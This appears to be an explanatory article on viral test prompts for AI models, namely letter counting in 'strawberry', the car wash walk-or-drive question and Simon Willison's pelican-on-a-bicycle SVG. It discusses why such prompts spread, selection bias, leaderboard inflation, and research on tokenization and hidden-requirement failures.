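# Simple public prompts as tests of AI models, and what happens when a famous one is fixed

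## What a test prompt is, with three examples

A test prompt is a short question or request that many people give to AI models to judge them. A prompt is the text a user sends to a model, and the models here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers test these models with long, carefully built exams. Test prompts are shared mostly by ordinary users, bloggers and journalists, and anyone can try one in a few seconds. Three well-known ones involve the spelling of a fruit, a trip to a car wash, and a drawing of a bird on a bicycle.

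The spelling question is "How many r's are in strawberry?" The wording varies slightly. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026) gives it in roughly that form, while 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* describes users asking how many times the letter appears in the word. The answer is three, one r after the t and two before the y, which is easy to check by counting the letters.

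The car wash question begins "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and ends "Should I walk or drive?" It spread on social media in February 2026, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* notes that seeing this takes no specialist knowledge. The short distance strongly suggests walking, but the unstated need to bring the car matters more.

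"Walk" could be correct on the strained assumption that somebody else is bringing the car. One of the model replies published by Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models, mentions this possibility before choosing driving. Rewording harms this test more than it harms the strawberry one. TechRadar paraphrases the question as whether it would be *quicker* to walk or to drive, and "walk" is arguably a fair answer to that. The version quoted by 9to5Google says "only 50 meters away", which doesn't change the right answer but makes the misleading hint a little stronger.

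The drawing request is "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, devised it and published it in October 2024. A model that outputs only text can draw in SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) because the format describes a picture in code, as a list of shapes with their positions, sizes and colours. A web browser turns that code into an image. In a transcript on Willison's GitHub account (simonw, 2026), the model first sets up a canvas 400 units wide and 300 high, then draws a brown line from edge to edge for the ground, 50 units above the bottom, followed by the bicycle. According to *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle* (Glaser, 2025), Willison usually gives the model one attempt, with no chance to look at the result and correct it.

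Many different drawings could be right, but people can judge them because they know what bicycles and pelicans look like. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) praises one drawing for its spoked wheels, correctly shaped frame and pedals, and for the pelican's beak and legs long enough to reach the pedals. When a model does well on the short prompt, he uses a harder version that names the features he looks for, including spokes, a large pouch, visible feathers and a bird that is clearly pedalling. Faults are just as easy to list. Willison (2026) quotes Elon Musk criticising one drawing because nothing joined the pedals to the rear wheel, both legs were on the same side, and the handlebars were disconnected. Viewers will agree that a piece of the frame is missing, even if they might rank two decent drawings differently.

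### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to predict which piece of text is likely to come next. These pieces, called tokens, are often longer than a letter and frequently whole words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and shows that different models split "strawberry" differently. The model receives an identifying number for each token, not the ten letters in the word, which is a large part of why the spelling question is hard.

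Developers set the parameters in two stages. In pretraining, they have the model predict the next token at every position in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and adjust the parameters to make the real next token a little more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue text fluently but does only that, so it might follow the strawberry question with a second quiz question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model further on requests paired with good replies, then reward it for replies of the kind that human raters prefer. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, they can reward correctness directly.

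A model's pretraining text ends at a date called the training cutoff, which affects whether the text could include a given test prompt. Barolo gives the cutoff of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as 30 September 2024. Willison (2025) reports in *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription* that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, has a cutoff of January 2025. Willison published his pelican prompt on 25 October 2024, 25 days after GPT-5's cutoff but before Gemini 3 Pro's. Neither model's pretraining text could contain a car wash question that spread in February 2026. The cutoff alone does not show whether a model was trained on a prompt, because post-training material can be newer and the companies behind commercial models disclose little about their data.

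A model can answer the same prompt differently even when its parameters are fixed. Part of this variation is chance. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn. If a model had a 60% chance of answering "drive", about two in five people who tried the prompt would get a wrong answer.

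The rest comes from the text surrounding the prompt. A chatbot's operator normally places a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before the user's message, and the app may add notes from the user's earlier conversations. Wunderlich, in *About the AI Roundtable*, recalls people pasting the car wash question into chatbots with their own memories and settings and getting different results. Some systems can also search the web. The model writes a search request, and the software runs it and adds the results to the text the model uses to compose its reply. When Opper put the car wash question to Sonar Pro, a search-connected model from Perplexity, the reply cited pages about the "AI car wash test" and described how other models get it wrong. The reply was correct, but the model had those pages to draw on and may not have worked out the answer itself.

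Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before replying. In an earlier pelican transcript (simonw, 2025), the model lists the parts of the bird and the bicycle and plans to put the bird on the seat before it writes any code. Users can often set the length of this reasoning. Willison (2025) gave the prompt to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash twice, once with 10,391 tokens of reasoning and once with none, so identifying each test requires the reasoning setting as well as the model's name.

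### Answer, skill and general quality

People ask a chatbot to count the r's in "strawberry" to test the chatbot, not because they need the count. They use the answer as a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for something hard to observe. The answer ("three") stands in for a specific skill, counting letters in written words, and that skill in turn stands in for general quality, which people variously call intelligence, reasoning or reliability. With the car wash prompt, the skill is noticing a requirement that the question leaves unstated. With the pelican prompt, it is arranging shapes by coordinates to form an unfamiliar scene.

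Either step can fail. A model that replied "three" to every question about r's would get strawberry right without counting. Li and colleagues make the same point about "drive", which a model could answer either because it accounts for the need to bring the car or because it favours driving in any walk-or-drive question. They separate the two by changing the errand. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the sensible answer is to walk, but a model that always favours driving will still recommend the car. Conversely, a model that usually counts correctly can sample a wrong token and get one count wrong.

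It is harder to check whether skill at one of these tasks reflects a model's general quality. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of machine-learning datasets, holds that success on a test of this kind must depend on capabilities that one can define outside the task and that transfer to other tasks. Letter counting is easy to define, but its transfer is doubtful, because a few lines of ordinary code can count letters perfectly and do nothing else. The car wash question is more likely to test a skill that transfers. Li and colleagues compare it to recommending a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill the prescription, or a cheap copy shop that cannot certify a document, and people do ask for that sort of advice. Drawing the pelican has some direct use because, as Willison (2026) notes, a user can edit a picture made of code. None of these results is enough to judge a model as a whole.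 TechRadar ends its article by asking whether models are getting smarter or only better at the tests people keep setting them.

### Benchmarks, demonstrations and trick questions

Willison calls his pelican prompt a benchmark, and in casual use the word fits any test of a model. The formal sense is narrower. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, meant to represent particular tasks or abilities and adopted by a community of researchers as a shared way to compare methods. A metric is a rule for summarizing successes and failures, typically as a single score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adapts this definition to current AI models. A test prompt also has a community that uses it for comparison, but it lacks a benchmark's many items and usually its fixed scoring.

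A product demonstration can use the same words as a test prompt. Google showed a pelican on a bicycle in the keynote of its 2025 developer conference, and Glaser notes that AI companies use the prompt in their marketing for new models. In a demonstration, the company chooses what the audience sees. It can run the prompt twenty times and show the best result, or drop the prompt if every result is poor, whereas a user who types it in sees whatever the model produces.

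A test prompt can be a trick question but doesn't have to be, because the term "test prompt" describes how people use a prompt, not how it was written. The car wash question is both, since the 50 metres are there to mislead. The strawberry question contains no trap for a human reader, and the pelican request is difficult but not a trick.

One test prompt comes close to being a benchmark. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) set out to run the car wash question "properly". He sent the same wording to every model ten times, 530 calls in all, with no system prompt, forcing a choice between "walk" and "drive" and asking for a reason. *Sionna Bench* (2026), a paper about benchmarking in wireless communications, uses a loose definition that allows a benchmark to be "a test or a set of tests", but still requires a comparison worth making, a performance measure, and a sample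 of tasks that suitably represents the whole problem domain. Wunderlich's test has the first two, but its sample is a single question. Repeating the question gives a better estimate of how often a model answers it correctly, but doesn't add other tasks, so this is still a test prompt rather than a benchmark.

To test more than the one famous question, a tester needs variants, which are prompts that call for the same skill but are not famous. "Cranberry" is a variant of "strawberry". For the pelican, Willison proposes other creatures on other forms of transport, and Willison (2025) describes a project in which Tom Gally ran 30 prompts of the form "Generate an SVG of [A] [doing] [B]".

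Variants also help distinguish two ways a developer can "fix" a famous failure. A narrow fix corrects the answer to the famous prompt but not to its variants. A general fix improves the underlying skill, so the model does better on the famous prompt and its variants together. Following an idea from *Data and its (dis)contents*, one can define a task by its rule (given a letter and a word, return the count) or by a list of questions with their correct answers. A narrow fix corrects one entry on the list, while a general fix brings the model closer to following the rule.

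Either kind of fix can happen without the developer intending it. Contamination is the presence of a test question, or discussion of it, in a model's training data, and a question that thousands of people post online could easily end up there. Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, chose that subject partly because he was fairly sure that no SVG files of it were around "(yet)" to be included in training data. Deliberate effort can also make a test less useful, because a measure tends to stop measuring well once people aim at it (Goodhart's law). A test is saturated when nearly every current model passes it. General fixes, narrow fixes and contamination can all cause saturation, and the correct answers to the famous prompt look the same in each case.

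## How one prompt becomes a shared test

People try out new chatbots with all sorts of questions, but few of those questions spread. The ones that do are easy for anyone to try and check, and the whole exchange fits in a screenshot. The result is surprising given what else the model can do, and users can repeat the test on the next model. These properties make a prompt easy to share, but they don't show that it measures anything well.

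### What makes a prompt easy to pass on

Anyone with a free chatbot account can run the strawberry, car wash and pelican prompts, but developers who pay by the token see a wide range of prices for the pelican. A drawing by Gemini 2.5 Flash cost Willison 0.0747 cents (Willison, 2025, *159 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*), while one by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning setting cost 88.71 cents (Willison, 2026, *161 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*). His newer prompt is much harder to run. It asks for a 3D animation in which "yonkers" (presumably the city next to New York) stands up as a giant robot and stomps around Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn on real map data. He runs it in coding tools at high effort settings, and few casual users will copy him.

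Anyone can check a model's answers to the famous prompts in a few seconds, without training. Willison quotes Anthropic's announcement that its Fable 5.2 model "solved two open problems in the physics of black holes". That is a far greater achievement than counting three r's, but a physicist would have to check the answer to a prompt that asked for one of those solutions.

The strawberry and car wash exchanges fit on a phone screen, and the pelican test produces a picture. When Willison tried Meta's Muse Glimmer in August 2026, he also asked it "how does auth work?" about the code of Datasette, his database tool. The answer came at the end of a long transcript of the model looking through files. This is a sensible test for a programmer choosing a model, but nobody can judge the result at a glance.

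A failure is worth sharing when it contrasts with the model's other abilities. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) opens with such a contrast: language models solve complex mathematical problems and handle coding tasks, yet Gemini and DeepSeek both advised walking to the car wash. The strawberry question has the same contrast, but a request for next week's lottery numbers does not, because nobody expects the model to succeed.

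People share both good and bad results from the pelican prompt. In *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison told his audience that most of them would fail to draw a bicycle, that pelicans are also hard to draw, and that they are the wrong shape for cycling. A bad drawing is therefore not very embarrassing, and it is more surprising that a program that only writes text can draw a pelican on a bicycle at all.

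Repeating a test means giving each model the same input, which is easy when the input is a line or two of text. In the same talk, Willison describes a request that nobody else could repeat. He gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asked it to put her in a pelican costume. The picture included a "Half Moon Bay" sign he hadn't asked for, which he attributed to ChatGPT consulting notes from his earlier conversations.

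Testers also learn less from repeating a prompt once models start to pass it. Answers like "three" and "drive" are either right or wrong, but pelican drawings vary in quality, so by the tenth release testers learn more from the drawing than from the counting question.

### Why people settle on the same prompt

Plenty of prompts have these properties. "How many r's are in cranberry?" would work for nearly everything that people use the strawberry question for, but users asked about strawberry more often than other fruits.

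The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of situation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to name heads or tails, where they would win only if a partner they couldn't talk to named the same one. Of 42 people, 36 said heads. Heads is no better than tails, but each person expected the other to find it the more obvious choice. Options that people converge on in this way are called focal points.

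Chatbot users have an easier problem than Schelling's players because they can see what others have posted, so they can settle on a prompt mostly by following precedent. Readers already know the strawberry question and how other models did on it, whereas somebody who posts a model's answer about cranberries has to explain the question and provide other models' results.

The advantage of sharing a prompt grows quickly with the number of people who use it. Suppose 100 people each test a different model. If they all use one prompt, a reader can directly compare 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of models. If they split evenly over ten prompts, each prompt gives only 45 pairs, or 450 in total. A newcomer therefore gets the most comparisons by picking the prompt that most others already use, even if a better one exists, and that choice makes the prompt more popular still.

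This explains why a prompt stays famous better than it explains how it became famous. The properties above narrow thousands of candidates to far fewer, and which of those takes off probably depends on who happened to post it and who happened to see it. Nothing in the process selects for accuracy, so people can coordinate on a poor test.

### The car wash question in 2026

A Mastodon user called Kévin (@knowmadd) posted the car wash question on 15 February 2026, the date Li and colleagues give. He had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said to walk. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that the post then reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it received 1,499 points and 943 comments. Commenters argued about why models miss requirements that people take for granted. Some connected this failure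 to the frame problem, the old AI problem of how a system can tell which unstated facts matter.

Opper's test of 53 models came out on 19 February, four days after the original post. By then the question had "been making the rounds", felix089 wrote in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*.

Jo's paper, dated 25 February, grew out of a chance result in a routine test. An interview-coaching system called InterviewMate answered "drive", while every standalone model Jo tried said "walk". Jo wanted to know which part of the system's long prompt made the difference. The experiment involved asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times under each of six conditions. With no system prompt, the model never said to drive. When instructed to write out the situation, task, action and result in order, it got 17 of 20 right. When the prompt instead described the user's car and where it was parked, the model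 got 6 right. With the full set of instructions and background, it got all 20 right.

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same question on the newer Sonnet 4.6. The four-step instruction alone gave 100 correct answers out of 100. The same instruction gave 0 correct answers out of 20 inside one longer prompt of the kind used in a real product, and 6 out of 20 inside another.

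Jo liked the question for some of the same reasons as the people who shared it. It has one correct answer and is simple enough that an experimenter can change one thing at a time. Jo lists the reliance on a single question among the study's limitations, and later researchers addressed this by writing many more. Li and colleagues built a set of 500 prompts around several kinds of hidden requirements. By July 2026, five months after the question appeared on social media, Wu and colleagues had a benchmark of 1,145 items and used the car wash as the opening example in their paper's introduction.

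The wording changed as the prompt spread. The original distance was 50 metres. Jo used 100, following a public set of car wash tests by Ryan Allen, and admits that this may make the question slightly easier. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the car wash is 100 feet away. Readers recognise all of these as the same test and can discuss it, but the versions aren't quite similar enough to compare one person's results with another's.

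### The pelican from joke to launch-day habit

The pelican prompt spread more slowly and depended far more on one person, Willison. He says it started as a joke, but he ended up learning a lot from it. After he published it in October 2024, he kept running it on new models and writing up the results.

On 20 May 2025, a pelican on a bicycle appeared briefly in the keynote of Google I/O, the company's developer conference. Willison tested a new Gemini model the same day on what he called "my personal benchmark, as seen in the Google I/O keynote!" About two weeks later, in a keynote at the AI Engineer World's Fair in San Francisco, he used the drawings to illustrate half a year of model releases (Willison, 2025, *The last six months in LLMs, illustrated by pelicans on bicycles*). He closed by showing the Google clip and joking that he would have to switch to something else. The clip shows that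 somebody at Google knew the prompt, but it is not evidence that Google trained a model on it.

He kept using the same prompt, as we would expect from the focal-point argument. Over the next five weeks he ran it on OpenAI's o3-pro, three Mistral models, Google's Gemma 3n, xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, in most cases within a day of release. A new prompt would have been less familiar to the AI companies, but he would have had no earlier drawings to compare with the new ones.

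Willison added the more detailed version of the prompt to his test on 18 November 2025, the day Google released Gemini 3 Pro, in *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription and a new pelican benchmark*. On 12 February 2026, three days before the car wash post, he wrote in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* (Willison, 2026) that the model's pelican was probably the best he had seen.

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies were using the image freely. On 5 September, Willison pointed out a pelican nearly two minutes into an OpenAI video introducing GPT-6 Astra to developers. Google's promotion for the public release of its Gemini 4 Carbon model later that autumn included a 3D game in which the player explores the company's campus as a pelican on a bike. In October, a pelican on a bicycle also appeared in a music video by the Dutch band De Staat.

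The best models now drew the pelican well so regularly that Willison began using the Yonkers animation prompt alongside it, noting that Gemini's pelicans had "all been great for a while now". He tried the new prompt first on Fable 5.2 and then on Gemini 4 Carbon, and by 17 November he was calling it his most recent benchmark prompt.

The pelican prompt still separated cheaper models from more expensive ones. In his grids, Google's low-cost Gemini 4 Hydrogen drew a plain bird on a basic bicycle, while Carbon added a sailor cap, a basket and a beach. He also used the grids to compare reasoning settings within one model, with the cost and often the time printed under each picture.

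A different use came to light on 20 November. Claire Vo, who runs an AI product for managers called ChatPRD, had found people abusing its free trials, often to resell access. One of their common prompts asked for pelicans on bicycles. Willison presumes they wanted to find out which model the product used, because each family of models draws in a recognisable style. He has used the prompt that way himself on unnamed preview models. The quality of the drawing hardly matters for this purpose, and the prompt works because there are so many labelled drawings to compare the result with.

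### Distrust of official scores

Shared prompts appeal to people largely because they are dissatisfied with the scores that companies publish. Willison counted 30 significant model releases in the six months before his 2025 talk and asked how anyone could tell which were good. He said he didn't like the benchmark numbers and was beginning to lose trust in the leaderboards.

He had some grounds for this. A few weeks earlier, Singh and colleagues (2025) had published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena, then probably the best-known public ranking of language models. Arena users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading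 up to the release of Llama 4. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that their policy on testing unreleased models was public.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. If a company submits 27 equally good versions, their scores differ only by chance, and the highest will on average be about two standard deviations (twice the typical chance error) above the true value. A reader who sees only the published score cannot correct for this.

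Other official scores are hard to find. xAI presented its Grok 4 results in a livestream, and Willison couldn't find the company's own written version. As far as Willison could tell, the scores for a DeepSeek model in August 2026 went out in a WeChat group. Someone copied them into a Reddit post, which moderators deleted, and they ended up as a text table on Hacker News. It is easier to type one sentence into the model and look at the result.

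Despite this distrust, Willison made a leaderboard of his own for the 2025 talk. He had GPT-4.1 mini pick the better pelican in 500 pairings and converted the results into chess-style ratings, at a cost of 18 cents. In his 2026 posts, he regularly quotes the index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, next to the latest drawings. He seems to want something he can see for himself as well as the numbers, and many people who share these prompts probably do too.

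### Which failures people get to see

If you run the prompt yourself, you don't have to rely on anyone else's honesty about the result. But most people see these tests as screenshots that someone else chose to post, which introduces selection bias.

Suppose a model gets 99% of easy questions right, and its users ask it 10,000 different ones. The 100 it gets wrong are real failures, and they would fill a long and convincing thread. Readers are much less likely to see the 9,900 correct answers, because few people post a screenshot of a chatbot getting an easy question right.

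To put rough numbers on this, say that users post half of the failures they see and one in a thousand of the successes. They would post 50 failures and about 10 successes. Somebody scrolling past would see the model fail five times out of six, when its real failure rate is one in a hundred. In general, if a model fails a fraction *f* of questions, and users post failures with probability *a* and successes with probability *b*, then failures make up this share of the posts:

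*fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*)

If the failure rate falls tenfold, to 0.1%, 5 of about 15 posts still show failures. If the better model also attracts ten times as many questions, there are 100 failures again. The number of failures in circulation depends on how many people are testing the model as well as on how good it is.

These figures are invented, and 1% is far too low for questions like the car wash. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on 142 prompts with a hidden requirement, and the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. On prompts where, as with the car wash, some object has to be at the destination, the average was 61.5%. So the famous question belongs to a type that models often get wrong, within a larger group that they mostly get right. Even the 84.2% doesn't measure accuracy in everyday use, because the prompts deliberately combine a requirement with a misleading cue.

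Researchers sometimes deliberately choose questions that models fail. While building their benchmark, Wu and colleagues had a strong model attempt each candidate question, which contained a trap. If the model failed and the question read naturally, the question was eligible for the final set. If the model avoided the trap, another model rewrote the question to make the trap harder to notice. The best of the 12 models they evaluated on the final set avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. They state that the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often the failures occur in ordinary use, so this result does not show that the best model fails at common sense nearly half the time.

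Because people choose which answers to share, a collection of screenshots showing failures doesn't establish that a model usually fails or that it is worse than another model. Both conclusions require knowing how many questions people asked, which the screenshots leave out. The failures are still real, however. One counterexample refutes a company's claim that its model never makes a mistake a child would avoid, however hard somebody searched for it. A developer whose product gives practical advice also has good reason to worry about a category with a 38.5% failure rate, regardless of how it came to public attention.

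The car wash question became famous because the chatbots of February 2026 failed it. They probably failed partly through bad luck, in the sampling or in the details of their training, and later models won't have the same luck. Later models should therefore do somewhat better on the question on average, even if nobody tries to fix it and their general ability stays the same.

The pelican test has less of this problem because Willison settled on the prompt in advance and posts the results for new models whether they are good or bad. In 2026 he called the drawing by Mistral Large 3 "terrible" and the one by Gemini 4 Carbon "lovely". There is still some selection. With Fable 5.2, he tried all five reasoning levels and displayed the best picture, which came from the second-highest level, with a link to the others. At the highest level, the model used all 128,000 of its tokens on reasoning and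 produced no picture.

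## Why capable models fail easy questions

The strawberry and car wash failures have little in common in their causes, though they look alike in screenshots, where a program that can write working software gets a child's question wrong. Miscounting letters has a lot to do with the form in which text reaches the model. The car wash question reaches the model with every relevant word intact, but the model gives more weight to the short distance than to the need to bring the car. We need to know what caused a failure to judge what it implies about a model's other abilities.

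### Why letters are hidden from the model

Before a model processes a question, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Modern models use byte-pair encoding, which, as Barolo explains, chooses tokens by how often they occur. It starts from very small units, such as single characters, and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. Common strings such as "berry" become single tokens, while rarer ones stay split into several.

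GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*). The model receives only a number for each piece, which it uses to look up an embedding, a long list of values learned during training. The number doesn't show how the piece is spelled. To answer straight away that "strawberry" has three r's, the model must have learned that "str" has one, "aw" has none and "berry" has two, and it must then add them up.

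A model can only learn how its tokens are spelled from text that reveals spelling, such as dictionaries, typing errors and words spelled out letter by letter. Models do learn a fair amount. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on tokens could recover correct spellings. But a model has to learn the spelling of each token separately. "Strawberry" with a capital begins with "Str", a different vocabulary entry from "str", and a leading space or bracket can also change how the word is split. Rabe and colleagues list versions of the word that use 22 different tokens between them.

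Developers accept this because tokens save work. A model has to make a separate, expensive prediction for each token it writes. "The capital of Spain is Madrid" takes 6 predictions with GPT-4o's tokens and would take 25 letter by letter, in an example from Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*

A model can get around much of the problem by writing the word out one letter at a time before it answers. Single letters are also tokens, so the model can count them. This method can still fail. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes long written-out counts for "strawberry" that ended in answers of 6 or 8. The model had reported a number that was correct for something else, such as all the r's in its own working.

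### What the counting studies found

Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to count the r's in 7,790 English words. It got 1,188 of them wrong, or 15.25%. The error rate was 12.98% for the letter a and 11.77% for m. The error on "strawberry" was therefore not an isolated case, but screenshots of such errors don't show that the model was right about 85% of the time.

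CharBench is much larger. Uzan and Pinter sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and asked seven models four kinds of question about them, telling the models to reply with only a number. Counting a given letter, which is the strawberry task, was the easiest. GPT-4o got 89.45% of those questions right, and the seven models averaged 77.34%. Finding a letter's position was harder, and GPT-4o got only about 64% right.

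CharBench then checked which properties of a word went with wrong answers. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. When GPT-4o counted letters, the correlation between its accuracy and the number of tokens (the pieces a model reads) in the word was 0.009. The correlation was −0.10 with the length of the word and −0.34 with the true number of times the letter occurred. GPT-4o therefore made more mistakes when there were more occurrences to count, and the number of tokens hardly mattered. "Strawberry" has three r's, so it is harder than most words. The usual wrong answer, two, also fits the tendency of models in CharBench to undercount.

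*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a different spelling task. Across 2,007 words, models did worse on longer words even after allowing for the number of tokens (a correlation of −0.446). The number of tokens mattered much less after allowing for length (−0.110).

These results are evidence against one version of the usual explanation, that "strawberry" is hard because the tokenizer cuts it in an awkward place. They don't test the broader claim that models count badly because they receive tokens instead of letters, since CharBench compares words split into different numbers of tokens and includes no words supplied as letters. Tokens did make a difference on questions about a letter's position, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer, with correlations of about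 −0.25.

Rabe and colleagues tested the broader claim more directly by training two models of roughly 800 million parameters on the same data in the same order. In one model, they mixed the spelling of each token into its embedding. That model got 27.4% of letter-counting questions right, against 12.6% for the ordinary one, and it answered "3" to a strawberry prompt where the other answered "2". These models are tiny by current standards, but supplying the letters more than doubled the score, so hiding them does harm. Even with the letters, the model got nearly three-quarters of the counts wrong, which suggests that counting is also difficult in itself.

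A model may also have the right count internally and not use it. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, examined twelve small open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. At each of a model's layers, which process the input in sequence, they trained a simple classifier to predict the letter count from the model's internal values. They report that the early and middle layers already carried information about the letters. They also copied internal values from one run into another to see which parts of the model changed the answer, and found a few late components that lowered the correct answer's probability.

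The same models scored close to 33% on questions whose true answers were evenly divided between one, two and three, which is what guessing would achieve. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was. This complicates the CharBench result a little, because a model that habitually answers "1" will look worse as the true count rises, even if it never counts anything. GPT-4o was too accurate for this habit to fully explain the correlation, but the habit could account for part of it in the weaker models.

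Conde and colleagues' second experiment also suggests that GPT-4o already had some of the information it needed to count letters. They fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on words labelled with their number of r's, then tested it on words outside the training set. Its error rate for r fell from 15.25% to 0.74%. For m, which the extra training hadn't covered, it fell from 11.77% to 1.60%. A model that had only memorised how many r's each token has would not have improved on m. The error rate for the letter a barely changed (12.98% to 12.62%), and Conde and colleagues don't explain why.

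The part of the usual explanation that still holds is that tokens don't show the model how words are spelled, so it has to learn spelling indirectly. It may then count incorrectly or fail to use what it has learned.

It is harder to say how well the newest models count, because the two large studies stop at GPT-4o and its contemporaries. Barolo, writing in 2026, says the strawberry failure persisted "until recently". Rabe and colleagues agree that many models have improved on the famous wording but say that recent ones still fail on small variants. Their evidence is a handful of chosen examples, which show that such errors still happened but not how often. A model that spells the word out in its reasoning, or runs a line of code to count the letters, avoids most of the difficulty, so a current model's result depends heavily on whether it does either.

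### How distance outweighs the car

Tokens don't explain the car wash failure. To find out what does, Li and colleagues used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. With the parameters, a researcher can calculate the exact probability the model assigns to each possible next word, instead of estimating it by asking the question many times and counting the replies.

They put the question to each model, added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

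*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score means the model rates "walk" as more probable than "drive", and each extra point multiplies the odds of "walk" by about 2.7. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 ("walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive") to +13.8 (about a million times as probable).

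Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving makes sense if it is far. Nobody can wash a car by walking to the car wash, whatever the distance. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the car wash scores would stay below zero throughout, and a graph of them would be roughly flat. If the need were only one influence among others, the car wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve but sit lower by a roughly constant amount, δ:

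*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + δ

All seven models followed the second pattern, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. The need for the car moved every model's score towards driving, but in six of them not far enough to overcome the preference for walking a short distance. Those six switched to driving only when the distance to the car wash reached a point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

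| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average shift (δ) | First tested distance favouring "drive" to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
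| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is the one that got the car wash question right. But the need for the car moved its score by only 2.5 points, almost exactly as much as it moved the score of Qwen3.5-27B, which got the question wrong. That small shift was enough because GPT-OSS-120B had little preference for walking to begin with, even for coffee 10 metres away. Qwen3-4B's score moved four times as much, but the model still favoured walking because its initial preference for it was so strong.

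So we can infer little from the correct answer about how GPT-OSS-120B handles unstated requirements in general. On Li and colleagues' broader set of hidden-requirement prompts, it came last of the 14 models, with 70.6% correct, and it got only 31.7% on the car-wash type. It also wrongly chose walking in two of six wordings of a question closely related to the famous one, about getting a flat tyre replaced.

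These scores measure which word a model favours before it has written anything. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to the coffee shop even at 100 kilometres, but it would be less likely to recommend that if it worked through the question first. Li and colleagues show that the answers vary as if the model were adding two influences together. They make no claim about what happens inside the models, and other internal processes could produce the same curves.

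The pattern also appears in full written answers, though. For 19 scenarios, Li and colleagues wrote three versions with a strong, a medium and a weak misleading cue (for example, a car wash "literally 50 meters" from the door, a ten-minute walk away, or about 2 miles away). Average accuracy across the 14 models rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue got weaker. The requirement was the same in all three versions, so a model that based its answer on the requirement would have scored equally well on each.

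### Knowledge that models don't apply

It seems unlikely that a model recommends walking because it lacks the fact that a car wash needs a car. Wu and colleagues tried to test whether missing knowledge explains such failures more generally with SaliTrap, a benchmark of trap questions. Each question asks for help with an impossible plan and surrounds it with figures. In one, the user wants to move 300 kilograms of sand using an ordinary open funnel, and asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. The sand would run out of the bottom. A model passes if its answer points this out and doesn't go on to plan the trips.

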